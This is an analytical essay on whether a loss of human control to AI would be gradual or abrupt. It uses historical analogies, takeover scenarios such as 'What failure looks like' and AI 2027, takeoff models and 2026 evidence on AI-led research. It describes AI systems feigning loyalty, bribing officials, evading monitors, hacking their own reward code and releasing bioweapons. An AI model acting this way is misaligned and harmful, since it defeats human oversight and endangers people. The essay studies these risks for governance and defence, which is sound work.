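| Pizarro in Peru, from 1532 | 168 men when he captured the emperor Atahualpa | Peoples who resented Inca rule, in an empire just emerging from civil war | The conquerors fought one another, and rivals killed Pizarro in 1541 |
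| Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean, 1507–1515 | A few ships, and at most a few thousand men | Local allies, as at Goa | Portugal held ports but not the interior |
| The East India Company in Bengal, 1757 | About 3,000 soldiers at the battle of Plassey, most of them Indian | Mir Jafar, an enemy general who held back his troops | The Company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765 |

In Mexico and Bengal, local people did most of the fighting on the conquerors' side, for reasons of their own. The Tlaxcalans wanted to defeat the Aztecs, and Mir Jafar wanted to rule Bengal. An AI system could similarly win helpers by offering to help a government defeat its rival or an executive take control of his company.

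The conquerors succeeded even though they were divided. In 1520, the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés with a Spanish force larger than Cortés's own. Cortés left Tenochtitlan, defeated Narváez, recruited his soldiers and went on to conquer the Aztecs. This should discourage people who hope to stay in control by playing AI systems off against one another, because the Aztecs got little lasting benefit from the conflict between the two Spanish armies.

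The East India Company also shows that an early failure may prove little. It went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, lost badly, and had to pay a fine before the emperor let it resume trading. An official at the Mughal court could reasonably have concluded that the Company was no threat. Seventy years later, after the empire had broken up into competing states, the Company won at Plassey.

Other causes of these conquests have no clear counterpart in AI. Smallpox killed a large part of Mexico's population in 1520. The Portuguese brought no comparable epidemic to India, which may be one reason they never got far beyond the ports. The conquerors could also retreat to a base the other side couldn't reach. But unless AI systems have copied themselves elsewhere, they run in data centres that belong to the people they would have to defeat.

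The choice of cases is also biased toward successes. Few people cite Narváez's next expedition, which landed about 300 men in Florida in 1528. Only four of them survived to reach Mexico. The famous conquests show that a small force can take over a large society, but estimating how often such attempts succeed requires counting the failures too.

### Chile in 1973

Chin uses the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973 as a precedent for sudden loss of control. The armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. Six months earlier, Allende's coalition had won 44% of the vote in congressional elections, up from 36% in 1970, but this support did not protect him once the military turned against him. The dictatorship that followed lasted 17 years and killed thousands of people. Chin takes the coup to show how quickly an established system can lose control to a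 powerful actor with different aims, and how hard this is to prevent or reverse. He accepts that humans carried out the whole coup, but thinks an AI might one day direct something similar remotely.

The comparison with the Chilean coup holds for the speed and for the uselessness of votes against armed force, but it fits badly with Chin's own description of sudden loss of control, in which a single agent carries out a plan. The coup needed the army, navy, air force and national police to act together, and General Pinochet, who came to lead it, committed himself only days beforehand.

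There were warnings before Chile's 1973 coup. In June, a tank regiment attacked the presidential palace, and the army's commander, General Carlos Prats, put down the revolt with loyal troops. Prats resigned in August after losing the support of his fellow generals, and three weeks later the army he had led overthrew the government. The officers' expectations of one another had changed between June and September. If an army relied on a single AI model for its orders, there would be no separate commanders to win over, and so no such process to observe.

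Chile's return to democracy also depended on Pinochet's need for the support of his fellow commanders, and an AI regime might not need anyone's support in this way. Pinochet lost a referendum on his rule in October 1988. On the night of the vote, before the government had conceded, the head of the air force told reporters that the opposition had won. The other commanders were not willing to ignore the result for Pinochet either.

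### Mechanisms and outcomes

An analogy is usable only if whatever produced the historical result could also operate with AI systems. Just under half of the coup attempts on Powell and Thyne's list succeeded, but an AI coup shouldn't be given the same odds, because that figure reflects human officers who chose their moment, misjudged their colleagues and sometimes lost their nerve. The Luddites help explain why workers might resist AI, but they are a poor guide to how much pressure workers could apply, since the mill owners still needed workers.

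Control changed hands at Plassey through a private bargain between an outsider and someone who controlled part of the defence. An AI system that pursued its own goals could make a similar bargain by offering an official money, information or a promotion, and the official might not know, or want to know, what he was giving it in return. Security services already look for such bargains between officials and foreign states, and could also look for them between officials and the AI systems they work with.

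Atahualpa's capture worked differently, because the Inca Empire depended so heavily on his commands that whoever held him could direct much of it for a while. Whatever role smallpox, horses and steel played in the conquest, a defence ministry can check whether it has the same weakness by asking which single person, password or AI system could halt or forge its orders.

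## Can a transition be gradual and abrupt at once?

A transition can be gradual in one respect and abrupt in another, as it is in several of the best-known scenarios. Growth in capability, the transfer of decisions, people's awareness of that transfer and the loss of the ability to reverse it can all happen at different speeds. For example, a defence ministry might take ten years to become dependent on one AI system, and whoever controls that system might need only an hour to exploit that dependence.

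### A slow build-up with a sudden end

In the second part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes a handover that goes smoothly for years and then breaks down all at once. The problem starts in training, which tries out a vast number of ways for a system to behave and keeps those that score well. Some of the resulting systems may seek influence for its own sake. They would score well too, because doing the job properly gets them more influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would do so by default.

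Such systems would be hard to remove. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best way to gain influence. Monitoring helps only while the monitors have some advantage in understanding over the systems they watch. Once the systems are too sophisticated for people to monitor, AI monitors have to do it, and they may seek influence too.

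At first, the systems gain most by being useful. They earn money for their owners and give sensible advice, so people consult them more often. Occasionally, one fails visibly. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or a police system might seize resources to avoid being shut down. People deal with each case as it comes, but Christiano points out that if they are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them.

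Eventually society reaches a point where it could not recover if much of its automation failed at once. A system that seeks influence then has more to gain from the aftermath of a breakdown than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first become impossible.

Some invented numbers illustrate why. Suppose a country can recover as long as it loses less than 60% of its essential services at once. AI runs 45% of them, a share that rises by three percentage points a year. In peacetime, a failure of all the country's AI systems would remain recoverable for another five years. But if a war destroyed a further 20% of services, the same failure would be unrecoverable today. The gradual rise in AI's share reduces the size of the shock the country can withstand, and the timing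 of a large enough shock determines when an AI failure becomes unrecoverable.

The breakdown itself could spread quickly. A few systems respond badly to the shock, which puts other systems in conditions far from those they were trained for, and they start to fail too. Frightened people make it worse. Christiano thinks this might at first look much like any other collapse of a complex system, but it would leave behind influence-seeking AI systems that people probably could not get rid of.

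He also describes a version without an obvious catastrophe. Military leaders give an order and find that it is ignored. They try to respond, but their response depends on the same automated institutions, and by then it may be too late. A reader of the post warned that such descriptions can make events sound gentler than they would be, because AI systems that ran the armed forces could also use those forces against people.

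The scenario requires AI to be widely used before it becomes extremely capable. Christiano accepts that this is less likely if capability grows very fast, but he expects that much the same problems would then arise inside a single laboratory. The failures also have to be correlated, because if half of a country's systems kept working and stayed loyal, people could use them to contain the rest.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

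Financial markets have already seen slow adoption followed by sudden failure on a small scale. On 6 May 2010, the main US share indices plunged and rebounded within half an hour, temporarily wiping out almost $1 trillion in market value. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that one very large order to sell futures contracts had triggered the fall, and that high-frequency trading algorithms had deepened it by selling as well. Chin offers the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because the market's fall took only minutes but followed a years-long move to automated trading.

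The precedent is good evidence about causes. For the crash to happen, it was enough that many firms had automated the same kind of decision, so that one program's sales triggered another's. It did not require any algorithm to seek influence or any firm to want a crash.

The crash is weaker evidence about outcomes, since the market recovered the same afternoon. An automatic rule at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. People had lost control of prices for a few minutes, but they still controlled the rules of the market. For a crash like this to become a lasting transfer of control, AI systems would also have to run the exchanges and the bodies that supervise them, or people would have to depend on the AI systems too heavily to overrule them.

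The pause worked because the exchange had set it up beforehand. No committee could have met, agreed on a diagnosis and halted trading in time.

### The race ending of AI 2027

AI 2027 is a detailed fictional scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It has two endings, and in the "race" ending everyone dies. The pace changes in a more complicated way than in Christiano's account, because capability rises quickly before the slow handover of control.

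In March 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain has AI that can match its best programmers. By September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, and the copies make a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week. Superintelligence follows in December, nine months after AI matched the company's best programmers.

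Agent-4 has goals of its own, but it doesn't try to escape from its data centre. As long as it appears loyal, OpenBrain will give it more responsibility and let it design its successor, Agent-5, which Agent-4 plans to make loyal to itself. Some researchers notice warning signs in tests, but they have no proof. In one ending, OpenBrain establishes that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, and AI spends more than two years building robots and factories while people remain alive and mostly content.

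In mid-2030, a later system, Consensus-1, decides that people are in the way. It releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed through major cities, then triggers them, and most people die within hours.

Someone who dated this takeover by the attack would put it in 2030, but the last good opportunity to prevent it was probably in late 2027. In between, people experienced a boom, and almost nothing happened that they would have recognised as a seizure of power.

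Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, doubts that the final attack would succeed. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that the scenario lets only the AI benefit from several years of extraordinary technology. If people had it too, biological weapons would be far less certain to work. For example, people might have sensors that detect a new pathogen in the air long before it has infected everyone. He also wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own machines and is loyal to them.

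In the discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answers that nobody in the race ending ever learns how to make AI loyal to anyone, though OpenBrain mistakenly believes it has. Academics or small companies might find a method in 2028, but that would be too late, and OpenBrain or its AI might sabotage their work, for instance through regulation.

This is a fair answer within the story. It also means the attack works largely because people spent the quiet years relying on systems that were working against them, when they could have built defences. If even one highly capable system were loyal to people in 2030, Buterin's objection would be much stronger.

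### Continuous growth can still be fast

*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post, illustrates how a continuous curve can be steep by comparing AI progress with the face of Mount Everest. No point on the slope is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but skiing down it would still be very dangerous.

The post is about a model by Tom Davidson, who later co-wrote Forethought's report on coups. He estimated how long it would take to get from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. His central prediction was that this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI following within another year.

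A reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* compares the method to a macroeconomic model. The method tracks world output, spending on AI training, and research into chips and software. The most important quantity is the "FLOP gap", the ratio of the computation needed to train AI at the end of takeoff to that needed at the start. As AI takes over more cognitive work, it speeds up the research that makes computation cheaper and algorithms more efficient, so the later part of the gap takes less time to cross.

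For example, suppose the gap is a factor of 10,000, or four successive tenfold increases. If each took a year, takeoff would last four years. If AI's help with research cut the four steps to 12, 9, 6 and 3 months, it would last two and a half years, with no jump at any point. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

Davidson's results depend heavily on how much computation human-level AI requires, which nobody knew when he built the model. His median guess was 10^36 operations using 2020 algorithms. If the true figure were 10^31, a hundred thousand times less, he would put the chance of a takeoff shorter than one year at about 40%, and shorter than three years at about 70%. The case for a continuous takeoff is therefore much stronger than the case for any particular length.

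Davidson also allows for a diffusion gap, so the effects on the world may lag behind the capabilities. But three years would be little time to respond, even for a government that noticed at the start. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024.

People involved with Davidson's work, including Kokotajlo, have discussed how control might pass in such a world. In one scenario, companies give millions of AI assistants most of the economy to run. The assistants are only roughly aligned, and their goals differ from people's in unusual situations. The assistants later hold most of the wealth, but they keep something like the existing laws because they have many different goals and need a way to settle disputes. People end up poor and with little influence, but they survive under the same laws as the AIs.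 Kokotajlo gave something like this only about a 5% chance of working.

One reason for his pessimism is that AI systems would avoid a fight only while people could still do them serious damage, and people would gradually lose that ability as AI took over more of the work. After that, people's safety would depend on whether any AI systems valued them, or feared that a coalition willing to discard people would discard those systems next. That fear is less likely if all copies of each company's model act as one bloc, because a handful of blocs could make treaties with one another without any law that protected weaker parties.

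A slower takeoff also allows bargains that would be pointless with a single system strong enough to take over. In one proposal, a government or company offers amnesty to any misaligned AI that turns itself in. A system that wanted paperclips might get a million of them, and researchers could then find out where its training went wrong and recall other copies. Kokotajlo mainly worried about whether people would keep their side of the deal.

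These scenarios involve factions, treaties and declining powers, like a long political history, but all of this might happen within three or four years. A parliament would face a new balance of power at every election.

### Steady progress with one winner

Gradual progress across an industry might also let one project dominate everyone else. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* treats the pace of progress and whether one project dominates as separate matters. It lists Christiano and Kokotajlo as agreeing that the world changes a great deal before AI reaches a critical level, that an intelligence explosion follows, and that no project suddenly has better AI than everyone else combined. They differ over whether one project can still gain a decisive strategic advantage.

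Kokotajlo argued in August 2019 that a transition could be both gradual and abrupt. He started from Christiano's suggestion that AI might resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He thought a 30-year technological lead was enough to conquer the world in the industrial age, and guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have been a strong favourite against the entire world of 1910. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the necessary lead shrinks to between 0.3 and 3 years, and AI companies might plausibly have leads of that size. A company could keep its lead by keeping its discoveries secret while using those that others publish.

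He withdrew the central argument a few months later. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose an industry discovers 100 ideas a year, and the leading company has 300 that nobody else has. Its rivals would need three years to catch up. If the industry speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year and the company still has only 300 secret ones, its lead falls to less than four months. It would need 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

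Kokotajlo compares the companies to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This represents the case where every company keeps all its ideas to itself. If the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

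A sequel to the 2021 scheme of seven takeover scenarios restates the objection. If AI fits a hundred years of progress into one, a project with a one-year lead might be able to defeat everyone else. But if all of society speeds up equally, a one-year lead would be as hard to gain as a hundred-year lead is today, so one project would be no more likely to dominate than it is now.

The truth is probably in between, because some things would speed up more than others. AI could do research 50 times faster while engineers still changed jobs, spies recruited informants and companies negotiated licences at roughly the usual pace. Discoveries would then pile up inside a company faster than they leaked out. The sequel concludes that a faster takeoff makes a single winner more likely, though by a very uncertain amount.

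Kokotajlo still thinks one project could win if it did a large enough share of the research itself. He suggests that 30% of the strategically relevant progress might be enough at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also doubts that the winner would have to fight a war. In his scenario, AI systems first gain control of a company, which then gains control of the US government through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods. Christiano accepted that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war, but not that a smaller body such as a corporation could.

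The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) revisits the question with two rivals each one month behind OpenBrain. At Agent-4's pace, a month brings about as much algorithmic progress as four years did before. If the rivals speed up as well, they will have Agent-4's abilities a month later. OpenBrain's advantage would be large but brief, so much would depend on whether any human or AI was prepared to use it during that month.

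By the time of his review, Kokotajlo thought the most plausible disaster was a version of the second part of *What failure looks like*. He considered "correlated automation failure" a euphemism for powerful AI systems deciding that it is time to stop cooperating with people and form their own coalition, as in the multipolar takeover described earlier.

### A numerical illustration

A simple model shows how the same curve can be gradual for one institution and abrupt for another. The numbers are invented, and the model isn't a forecast. Let s(t) be the share of consequential decisions that AI makes at time t, and suppose it follows an S-shaped curve:

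s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0))).

Here t0 is the date on which AI makes half the decisions, and k sets the speed. AI's share of decisions takes 4.39/k years to rise from 10% to 90%. Suppose also that people notice the problem when the share reaches 10% and the point of no return is 30%.

| | Slow case (k = 0.5 a year) | Fast case (k = 50 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Rise from 10% to 90% | 8.8 years | 32 days |
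| Time to respond (10% to 30%) | 2.7 years | 10 days |
| Extra time if people notice at 5% | 1.5 years | 5 days |

In the slow case, a legislature that needs three years to respond finishes about four months too late, when AI already makes 33% of decisions. The transition is therefore abrupt for that legislature, even though it lasts almost nine years. In the fast case, data centre operators who have rehearsed a shutdown and can complete it in two days have eight days to spare.

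The legislature may also believe that it has enough time. When AI makes 10% of decisions in the slow case, its share is rising by 4.5 percentage points a year. A straight-line forecast from that point would put the share at 30% in 4.4 years, longer than the three years the legislature needs. But growth accelerates, without any sudden jump, and the share reaches 30% in only 2.7 years. If the legislature had noticed at 5%, it would have had 4.2 years.

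If there is also a 5% chance each year that an AI system suddenly seizes control, the chance of at least one seizure over the 8.8 years of the slow case is about 36%. A slow transition therefore doesn't rule out a sudden takeover, and may leave more time for one to happen. Even if the legislature responded in two years, there would be about a 10% chance that a seizure came first.

The timing of this risk depends on what causes it. If the risk is a constant 5% a year, the chance of a seizure before AI's share of decisions reaches 30% is about 13%. But the risk might instead grow in proportion to that share, from about 1% a year at the start to about 9% at the end. The total would still be about 36%, but only 5 percentage points of it would fall before the point of no return. In that case, a seizure would usually complete a transfer that people could no longer reverse, although they might not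 find this out until the seizure happened.

The model's curve only goes up, but people might take decisions back from AI, as Klarna did when it promised to rehire staff, or slow the rise without stopping it. The model also treats the point of no return as fixed, but a country that kept more trained staff could probably still recover at 40% or 50%.

The model also does not distinguish between sectors, or between important and trivial decisions. A national share of 30% could mean that AI makes 30% of decisions everywhere, or that it makes 5% in half of the state and 55% in the other half. If the second half included the army, the country might have passed its point of no return years before the average reached 30%.

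## Does the evidence so far point to an abrupt or a gradual transition?

Nobody measures the share of consequential decisions that AI makes, so there is no real data to compare with the invented curve above. Researchers measure how long a task AI can complete, how much work its developers give it, how many firms use it and how it behaves in tests. By late 2026 these measurements pointed to very different speeds, largely because some come from inside AI companies and others from the wider economy.

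### Steady growth in capability

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the best-known measure of capability. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks and give the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 50% horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that they expect it to complete half the time. Leading systems such as OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

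In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected a mistake that had made some recent horizons look up to a fifth too long, so the true doubling time is probably a little longer. Over a year, doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17. Starting from 16 hours, AI would reach tasks that take a person a month of full-time work in about two years at the slower rate and about ten months at the faster one.

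According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential curve fits the growth in these time horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A hyperbola rises towards infinity as it approaches a fixed date, which is roughly what one would expect if AI were already driving its own improvement. The exponential fit is therefore some evidence that such runaway growth had not begun by early 2025, but it can't rule out that it will begin later.

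METR's tasks have become too easy to measure the most capable models. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in May 2026, it warned that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR might not detect a sharp acceleration beyond that point until someone writes longer tasks.

The tasks also differ from most jobs. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, they need little background knowledge, and a computer can score the results. METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can reliably complete two-hour tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Before letting such a system run its procurement, a ministry would need to know whether the system could do that work reliably.

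Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice the earlier rate. In Epoch's data to September 2026, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress across the industry seems to have sped up once and then continued at roughly the new rate.

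### Research that AI leads

Inside AI companies, work has passed to AI much faster. Anthropic rates its own research and development on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1% of this work in February 2026 and 26% in August. AI either led or worked closely with people on more than 90% of the work, but none of it reached AL5.

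Anthropic derived these figures from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings, so an error in how the models judge their own contribution would affect the result. The figures also don't distinguish trivial from important work. A company could let Claude lead thousands of routine experiments while people still made every decision about what to build.

Staff from METR, an outside evaluator, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

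The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, where scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), including models from all developers reduces the ratio to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later gain, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR also had scores for unreleased models, which Epoch's public data can't include. An acceleration could therefore be under way inside one company for months before it appeared in the public trend.

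Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls, employees who used its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual gains need not speed up the whole company. METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in May, when it reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and found the staff survey too small and too poorly framed to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

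Even if the staff's answers are accurate, the company as a whole may gain much less. Suppose AI does half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. All the work together then takes 54% as long as before, so the company moves only 1.85 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes such a bottleneck at Anthropic, where Claude writes code faster than people can review it. The company can remove the bottleneck by letting AI review the code too, which would speed up research but also remove one of the points at which people check AI's work.

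### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. This is the start of the feedback that Bostrom described, but we cannot tell from a higher speed at one moment whether the speed will keep rising.

Whether progress accelerates depends on whether AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of the next advance. Suppose the first doubling of some ability takes 12 months. If each doubling makes research 50% faster but the next doubling 30% harder, the next two take about 10 and 9 months, and progress accelerates. If each doubling makes research 30% faster but the next one 50% harder, they take about 14 and 16 months, and progress slows. AI helps researchers work faster in both cases, and a single measurement of that speedup could be the same.

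METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress over the following 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Its baseline may also be misleading, because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

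Outsiders cannot easily check any of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable worry, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement of the company.

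Companies could provide better measurements without revealing trade secrets. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that benchmarks may not reflect how much research companies have automated. They propose several other measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital. If a laboratory's spending shifted from salaries to computers, outsiders would have a sign of automation that did not depend on anyone's opinion of Claude.

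### Slow adoption elsewhere

Most firms have moved far more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of US firms telling the Census Bureau they used AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months. Use is also uneven across countries. According to an Anthropic Economic Index report, Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its working-age population would predict, while Nigeria used it only a fifth as much as its own working-age population would predict.

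In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that slow adoption will keep change gradual. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and making the changes that people and organisations need to use them. The last step is usually the slowest. For example, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy for similar reasons, and think adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

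The argument fits the Census figures, and it is a good reason not to infer social upheaval from benchmark results. But an office can start using AI without rebuilding anything, and we can't tell from the share of firms that use AI whether an army could operate without it.

Firms can also become dependent on AI without dismissing anyone. In November 2026, Anthropic published interviews with 58 of its business customers. According to HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* (2026), employees had lost jobs to AI at only two of the firms, but about two thirds said they had hired fewer people because of it. Ten had hired more. Anthropic chose which customers to interview, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Still, a firm that stops recruiting may have few people in ten years who can do the work without AI, and this change would not appear in official redundancy statistics.

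One law firm noticed early that junior lawyers had fewer chances to learn by drafting once AI started writing first drafts. It responded by having junior and senior lawyers correct the AI's drafts together. This takes senior lawyers' time, which is part of what the AI was supposed to save.

### Seven months and twelve years

The S-shaped curve from the earlier illustration allows a rough comparison of the two speeds. If the share of research that Claude leads followed this curve, going from 1% to 26% in six months, it would take about seven months to rise from 10% to 90%. By the same calculation, US firms would take nearly 12 years.

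| | Observed change | Time from 10% to 90% on the same curve |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic research that Claude leads | 1% to 26% in 6 months | About 7 months |
| US firms that use AI | 18% to 22% in 8 months | About 12 years |

Two readings are not enough to show that either share follows this curve, and both could level off. The shares also measure different things, because a firm can report using AI after adopting a single tool, but Claude leads a task only if it does most of the work. Still, one time is almost twenty times as long as the other, and these problems don't easily explain so large a gap.

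The change inside Anthropic was abrupt for governments, if the test is whether institutions have time to respond. It took six months, a small part of the time the EU needed for its AI Act. It was fast even for the evaluators at METR. Anthropic finished training one new model in August or September and another in September or October, so its best system changed during METR's study.

Slow adoption makes some scenarios less likely in the near future. Christiano's breakdown requires a society that could not recover if its automated systems failed together, and a country where most firms do not use AI could probably recover. The economic part of gradual disempowerment is also less likely soon, because it requires AI to replace most human labour.

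However, a wide gap between laboratories and everyone else makes it more likely that very capable systems will appear when hospitals, police and software companies have barely begun to use AI for defence. Buterin replied to AI 2027 that people would have advanced technology of their own, but this depends on the technology spreading. If it doesn't, a company or its AI could gain a large lead over the rest of society while national adoption figures still look unremarkable.

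### Evidence that AI would resist control

Speed alone does not show whether AI systems would try to take control. Uuk and colleagues reviewed the experimental evidence on the properties such an attempt would require. Their method explains their cautious conclusion. Three of them independently rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, covered the whole of that property, and had findings that would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote. They classed a study's evidence as "speculative" if it was rated "insufficient" on any of these criteria, however striking its results.

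They then asked how stricter or more lenient raters might have judged the same studies.

| Property | Judgement | If raters were stricter | If raters were more lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Agency (planning and acting alone) | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, goal misgeneralisation | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
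| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |

Deception has the strongest support, from seven assessments, although most of the experiments strongly prompted the models. In a study of reward hacking, where a system exploits flaws in how developers score it, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to cheat. In fewer than 1% of later trials, the models rewrote their own scoring code, which nobody had trained them to do. Further training did not eliminate the behaviour.

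Two studies reached opposite conclusions about autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep the copies running. Surprisingly, the strongest study in the review, by Phuong and colleagues (2025), found that models failed its tests of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. That result is probably out of date, because the review covers systems only up to mid-2025 and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models now regularly recognise when someone is testing them.

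No study received the top rating for how well its results would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues doubt that studies of the most dangerous properties ever could, because nobody can responsibly release a system to see whether it escapes. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 accidentally provided some evidence of this kind, but mainly about reward hacking.

The review therefore gives some support to one assumption behind abrupt takeover scenarios, that AI systems may deceive the people overseeing them. It leaves out passive loss of control, so it is little help in judging how likely a gradual handover is.

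### What researchers have expected

Expert opinion has never clearly favoured one path. In a 2020 survey, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among several explanations. They received 75 replies.

On average, respondents gave 16% to the kind of superintelligent system Bostrom describes, 16% to the sudden breakdown in the second part of *What failure looks like*, and 18% to the slow loss of influence in the first part. They gave 26% to war and misuse, and the rest to other causes. The two takeover scenarios that end suddenly total 32%, compared with 18% for the gradual one, but one of the sudden endings follows years of gradual change. The respondents had also chosen to work on such risks, and they answered years before anyone could measure how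 much AI research was being led by AI.

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a broader group of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years. This question concerns takeoff, and respondents could expect a very fast takeoff and still expect people to remain in charge.

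### Can people still stop?

Developers stopped some work in 2026. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, notes that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company halted one kind of training for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In late September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

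These pauses are evidence that companies can interrupt training when something frightens them, but only weak evidence that an industry could stop for long. Each company decided for itself what to suspend and when to resume, and rivals could keep working in the meantime. Anthropic had argued in June that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads. It called for a way to slow or pause development that several laboratories in different countries could verify.

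Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September in an essay that called for regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it, and President Trump called fears about the technology "a hoax". Anthropic then finished training at least one more model. One would expect this from the company's argument about unilateral pauses, though Amodei's critics could also call it hypocrisy.

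Stopping the training of new models would not give people back the work that existing models already do. METR's central guesses allow a rough estimate of how much Anthropic would slow down if people took that work back. If research now moves at twice its old speed and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, then without AI it would move at 1.2 times the old speed, which is 40% slower than now. A company could survive that slowdown if its competitors did the same, but it might not be willing to accept it alone.

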